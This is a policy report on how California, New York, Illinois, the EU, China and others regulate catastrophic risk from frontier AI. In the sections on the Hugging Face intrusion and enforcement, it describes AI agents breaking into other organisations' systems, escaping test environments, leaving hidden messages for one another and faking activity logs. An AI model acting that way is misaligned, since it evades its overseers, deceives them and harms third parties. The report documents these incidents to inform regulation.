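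After training, a model may also solve harder problems if it makes many attempts or reasons for longer, but the threshold doesn't count the computing power this uses. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that works this way. The figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold reduction would put a model well below California's threshold. Ansari concludes that training compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first but inadequate as the only test.

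In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can keep much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the final law does not mention them. Curl suggests that California may need to count the large model's compute as well.

Counting the compute used to train the original model could bring companies that only fine-tune it under the law. Curl gives the example of the holiday-rental company Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the total training compute passed 10^26 operations, Airbnb might legally be a frontier developer. Neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check the total, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute.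 But if the original training did not count, companies could build near-frontier products on other people's models and escape the law. Curl would count all the compute but cover only companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that both the European rules and Biden's revoked order did so, with no independent technical way to check the figures.

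California has a weak process for revising its threshold. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and public comment closed in June 2026, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department may propose replacing compute with a measure of what models can do, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify the result.

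This review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion or the list of causes, which will stay the same unless legislators change them. From January 2028, yearly reports by New York's new oversight office may recommend changes to any part of the New York law, including what counts as a catastrophe.

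## What do American state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois now impose legal duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk. All three states mainly require developers to publish their plans for managing that risk and to follow them. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general sue developers that failed to do so. This negligence standard does not require any particular safeguard, but it lets a court find a company's precautions inadequate by comparing them with those of a careful developer.

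The bill would also have required developers to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The kill switch requirement applied to models that a company directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024), so it would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and legislature, would have overseen the system.

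Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters. OpenAI's leadership opposed it, and eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and put the state's lead in AI at risk.

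In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill based its threshold on size, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

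That complaint makes sense for software that screens job applicants or controls a power station, where the danger depends on the setting, but it is less convincing for misuse. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent can ask the same general chatbot that other people use for recipes, and the danger comes from the information the model contains and will output.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Analysts at the California Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". It imposes no duty of reasonable care and requires neither audits nor a kill switch. According to another Assembly analysis, one draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final text omits that requirement.

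Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have the heaviest duty. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses protections, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models it uses internally.

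SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safeguards they publish, but it does not prescribe any. If a company promises to filter requests for help with weapons, then turns the filter off to save computing power, it has broken the law. A company that says only that it will consider filters where appropriate, and never installs one, has probably complied, even though its model is no safer than the first company's. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

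SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks, but they must publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law would not stop a developer from withdrawing a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it explained why.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a model, can serve as the report.

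SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model used only inside the company, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and paused some internal work on it. SB 53 is meant to inform the state of such assessments, but the public knew about this one only because OpenAI chose to announce it.

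All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
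- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

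Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though they have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

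SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Employees can sue without waiting for the state to act, which makes this the strongest part of the law for individuals. They need to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. But these protections cover a small group, and an engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger has to rely on California's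 general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the publication and reporting duties. Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California Assembly (2025) summary of the amendments. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under that clause.

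A million-dollar fine is very little to a company of this size. If a developer skipped a promised safeguard that would have cost $100 million a year, the attorney general would have to prove more than 100 violations, each fined at the maximum, before the fines exceeded the saving. The statute does not specify whether each day without the safeguard is a new violation. The risk of being publicly found to have lied about safety is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

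### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She wrote in an accompanying memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the original ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

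The laws differ in how they supervise developers. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, even if their internal investigation is incomplete. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, naming their owners and official contacts. Registration is much less demanding than a licence because developers need not show that the model is safe. Those that fail to register or that file false information face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

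A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will run the system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can adopt rules to implement the act, a power that California did not give its agency. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. It could use its rulemaking power to require more detailed incident reports, but only within the legislature's definition of an incident.

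### What Illinois adds

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law copies most of its duties from the other two states' laws and adds the country's first compulsory outside audits of frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
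|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

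Auditors must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers often lack auditing experience.

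The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

SB 315 defines what the auditor examines, rather than leaving that to the developer. This would change how outside reviews work. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's systems in 2026, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

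The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. An auditor can therefore report that a company skipped a test it had promised, but has nothing to report if the company never promised the test, even if the test would have been useful.

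### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. According to Fortune (2026), the company's framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

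OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified this before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

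The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company wrote itself. A regulator would first have to decide what OpenAI had meant. If a court accepted the company's later explanation, developers could leave their frameworks unclear and decide on the meaning when a model was ready. Prosecutors could argue that an ambiguous framework is itself misleading, though the good-faith defence would help the company.

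Many frameworks were vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading companies twice a year, has since warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their safety commitments. SB 53 does not prevent companies from writing vague frameworks or retreating from their commitments, but it makes a retreat easier to notice.

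### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company's servers, which was the first serious test of California's incident-reporting rules. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition, which is the same in all three states. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a sort that did not occur. Only the fourth, deception, could apply, and it has several conditions that an incident must meet at once:

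1. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain in July, because the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task.
2. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This is arguably true, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not set out to provoke an escape.
3. The behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

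The case that the incident met the first condition has since become stronger, because METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Whether it met the third condition is also more open than the state's answer suggests, since that condition concerns what an incident reveals about risk, and agents' ability to break into a company without instructions is clearly relevant. But a developer could reasonably read the law as the state does, and a reporting duty that depends on such a close legal question will miss incidents that officials need to know about.

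The same late amendments that reduced the fines also limited reporting of some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Arnold and Llerena object that this defeats the purpose, since the government will hear about mass casualties anyway and needs the information beforehand. A developer may also be unable to tell whether an incident shows increased risk without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also let officials ask follow-up questions, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long the company took to notice.

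Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover other incidents. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but he is not a neutral judge, since he wrote the bill and is running for Congress partly on his AI record. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI makes the more cautious claim that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up compulsory audits earlier. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna do not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation should come from the federal government.

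OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes the request to an intrusion that the company disclosed even though SB 53 did not require it to.

### Enforcement through older laws

Nobody outside the companies and the state can yet measure compliance. Incident reports are confidential, and California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

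Attorney General Rob Bonta has gone further by using his general powers. He opened an investigation into the intrusion and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he alleged the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and complained that it had not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

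The complaint makes two claims, public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are much older than SB 53, and neither depends on its narrow definition of an incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure emerged from an investigation, not from SB 53's reporting requirement. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, and being included in the count does not make any of them a confirmed cyberattack.

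The fines would be even smaller than under SB 53. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking injunctions that could change how the company tests its models. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

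## How do Europe and other governments treat the same dangers?

The European Union regulates developers of powerful models more strictly than any American state does. Its AI Act requires them to reduce the largest risks as well as disclose them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply.

### What "systemic risk" means

Europe's counterpart to catastrophic risk is systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the core of the legal definition. The risk must come specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, involve foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model.

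Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this definition is relative, an older model can stop having high-impact capabilities as the best models improve, even though it remains just as useful to someone making a nerve agent.

*Article 51*, the European Commission's official copy of the classification rule, gives two ways for a model to qualify. Technical evaluation can show that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

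A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. It can also designate a model that the company never reported, according to EY (2025).

California's compute threshold determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, while Europe's only determines who bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also change Europe's threshold on its own, but California's technology department has to ask the legislature.

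### The duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* outlines the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which begin with notifying the Commission. Under Article 55, the provider must then:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
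- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack and theft.

The main difference between this list and American law is the duty to mitigate. A company might find that its model gives novices working instructions for a nerve agent, publish that finding and release the model unchanged. It could comply with SB 53 if its own safety framework allowed the release, but it would be breaking the law in Europe.

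These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the new dates, and the rules on systemic risk are not among those delayed.

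### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing or mitigation is enough. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Companies may sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and American rules.

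The Code's safety chapter lists four risks that need special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; sophisticated cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. California's definition has no equivalent of harmful manipulation.

A company that signs the chapter has to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable:

1. It defines tiers of risk based on capabilities that it can measure, with at least one tier that current models have not reached.
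2. It estimates when its models might pass the highest tier, so that the authorities have time to prepare.
3. It tests the model at set points, such as a given amount of training compute or a wider release.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, allowing a margin for error, and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could sign the Code and accept very different levels of risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. The comparison suits accidents better than misuse, because mechanical faults happen more or less at random, while an attacker keeps trying requests until one works. Officials can still challenge a company's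 choice, because the duty to mitigate comes from the Act and not from the company's own document.

Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault, which removes one reason not to report.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, but Article 55 still applies to it.

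### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. In serious cases the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

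The office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) describes them as the Commission's first regulatory move under the EU AI Act (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper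 summaries of their training data.

The next requests were about the summer's runaway agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

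The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, who said that both companies had filed incident reports. California's rules produced less, because officials there decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not have to be reported. But Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, which means that a reporting duty will not reveal the incidents they miss.

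On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission is under pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years.

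### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

A case against either company may depend on this question, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official thinks this happened with Hugging Face.

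That reading is awkward because a developer would have no duty under the Act to build a secure test environment, yet could be fined if the environment failed. Bloomberg's sources describe another theory, that the escapes show the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. This theory would place the duty at the research stage, where it could do some good, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

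California is clearer here, because SB 53 expressly covers development and internal use.

### A biology model that the rules miss

ESM3 is a protein-design model made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the two larger ones are available only through a service with safety filters.

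Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this on the model's documentation, not on any experiment, so their evidence of risk is weaker than their legal argument. Other researchers doubt that such tools add much danger.

Under the Act, a model can pose a systemic risk only if it is a general-purpose model, able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act leaves unclear whether many different tasks within biology would count. The criteria in the Commission's non-binding guidelines are more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet the language criterion. But the annex that guides the Commission's designations lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to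 consider, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could remove or loosen the language test in its guidelines.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a specialised model can qualify directly.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls.

They prefer the first two together. But changing the language test might not be enough to cover the version anyone can download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, which looks far too high for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. With the 771 billion units they cite, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^21, well below the guidelines' threshold. The higher figure fits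 the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The small model could still be designated, but designation couldn't recall the copies people already have.

### Europe and California compared

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Kinds of harm | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Death, serious injury and property damage from listed causes |
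| Must it be a single incident? | No | Yes |
| Training compute | Above 10^25, but the company can contest it | Above 10^26 |
| Duty to reduce risk | Yes, in the law itself | Only as the company's own framework provides |
| Can officials test the model? | Yes | SB 53 gives them no such power |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

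The European definition can cover several cases that California's leaves out. A cyberattack that a person supervises can still harm public security, and a week without water in a large city could count even if nobody was seriously hurt. Thirty separate deaths linked to a chatbot might also count, if they resulted from the model's high-impact capabilities.

Because the EU's definition is broad, developers cannot easily predict what EU regulators will regard as a negative effect on society as a whole, whereas they can check a possible disaster against California's numerical thresholds. A broad definition also gives officials more discretion, which is a disadvantage if they use it badly or give in to political pressure.

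California does more than the European Code to inform the public. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, whereas companies that follow the Code send the full documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the two systems, which found that neither requires companies to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

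### China's emergency planning

China's government treats AI as a possible source of national emergencies. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into four phases: preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. In their study of China, Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks would fit well into the first two phases, because a developer would decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous and then keep testing for them.

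China's main binding rule is stricter in form than anything in Europe. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessment mostly covers content and consumer protection. For example, the company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. A model could pass without anyone measuring whether it helps novices make a virus. An October 2025 update to the country's Cybersecurity Law, which is also binding, added language on monitoring AI risks.

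China's documents that deal directly with catastrophe are not binding. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the committee's emergency guidelines sort incidents into four severity levels. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make catastrophic-risk tests and safety frameworks compulsory, and companies' record on voluntary promises supports their case. By their account, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised, and a survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Western companies have broken the Seoul promise too, since eight of the twenty eventual signatories had published nothing.

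Chinese regulators can act quickly without a special law. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over concerns about data security. Expert opinion in Beijing also seems to be moving toward binding limits. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which was written largely in Beijing but does not represent government policy, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut a system down.

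### The United Kingdom, South Korea and other countries

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. Its work is still useful. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people, as Schwab and colleagues report. The cases also show that a government tester can have the same containment problems as a company.

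South Korea has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which Levy and Perl date to January 2026. A company whose system took at least 10^26 operations to train must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and prepare to handle safety incidents. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so the law relies on companies' willingness to cooperate with the government.

Most other governments have more guidance than law. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have no frontier developer of their own. These jurisdictions can neither license nor tax the companies whose models they are trying to govern. Only 22 per cent of the provisions the study found were in binding law, and outside the EU none required a model's developer to evaluate it.

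People outside Europe may still benefit from European rules, depending on how developers comply. Schwab and colleagues describe one view that a company can write detailed risk assessments for Europe and offer much less elsewhere, because extra paperwork is cheap. The opposing view is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and maintaining a different model for each market is expensive. Each view can be true of different safeguards. If a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the model will refuse them in every market where the company releases it, but the company could switch on a filter for European users alone.

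## What have the White House and Congress done?

Unlike the European Union, the United States has no national law that requires AI developers to guard against catastrophe. Presidents have acted through executive orders, an export-control directive and a voluntary accord. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the federal government halt a dangerous model, but Congress has passed none.

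### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the weights and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, low enough to cover the largest version of ESM3, the protein model that Europe's rules may miss. The order required disclosure only to the government, and a company could still release a model that did badly in every test.

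In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty ended.

The new administration at first put more effort into stopping state laws than into replacing Biden's order. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill similar to California's SB 53, and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that officials' attitude changed markedly in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities.

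On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies would find and fix software flaws, and a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can choose whether to give the government access before release.

### How Washington halted two Anthropic models

Ten days later the administration used a compulsory power. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, a similar model with extra cybersecurity and biological safeguards, for wider use. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the directive that Anthropic says it received on 12 June. The government cited national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign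 national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Export controls can work this way because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The directive did not mention American customers, but Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique involved minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. This is an argument about marginal risk that includes rival models in the baseline. It would fail under SB 53, because the law's exclusion for public information does not cover what other models can provide. This account is Anthropic's own, so it is little help in judging how strong the government's evidence was.

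The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The episode showed that Washington can already stop a frontier model within days, without passing a new law or first persuading a judge that anyone is likely to die. It also gave developers a reason to fear that power. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, which makes a political motive easier to suspect but doesn't prove one.

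### The White House Accord

After the summer's runaway agents and the industry's own calls to slow down, Trump chose a lighter approach. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

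1. It monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
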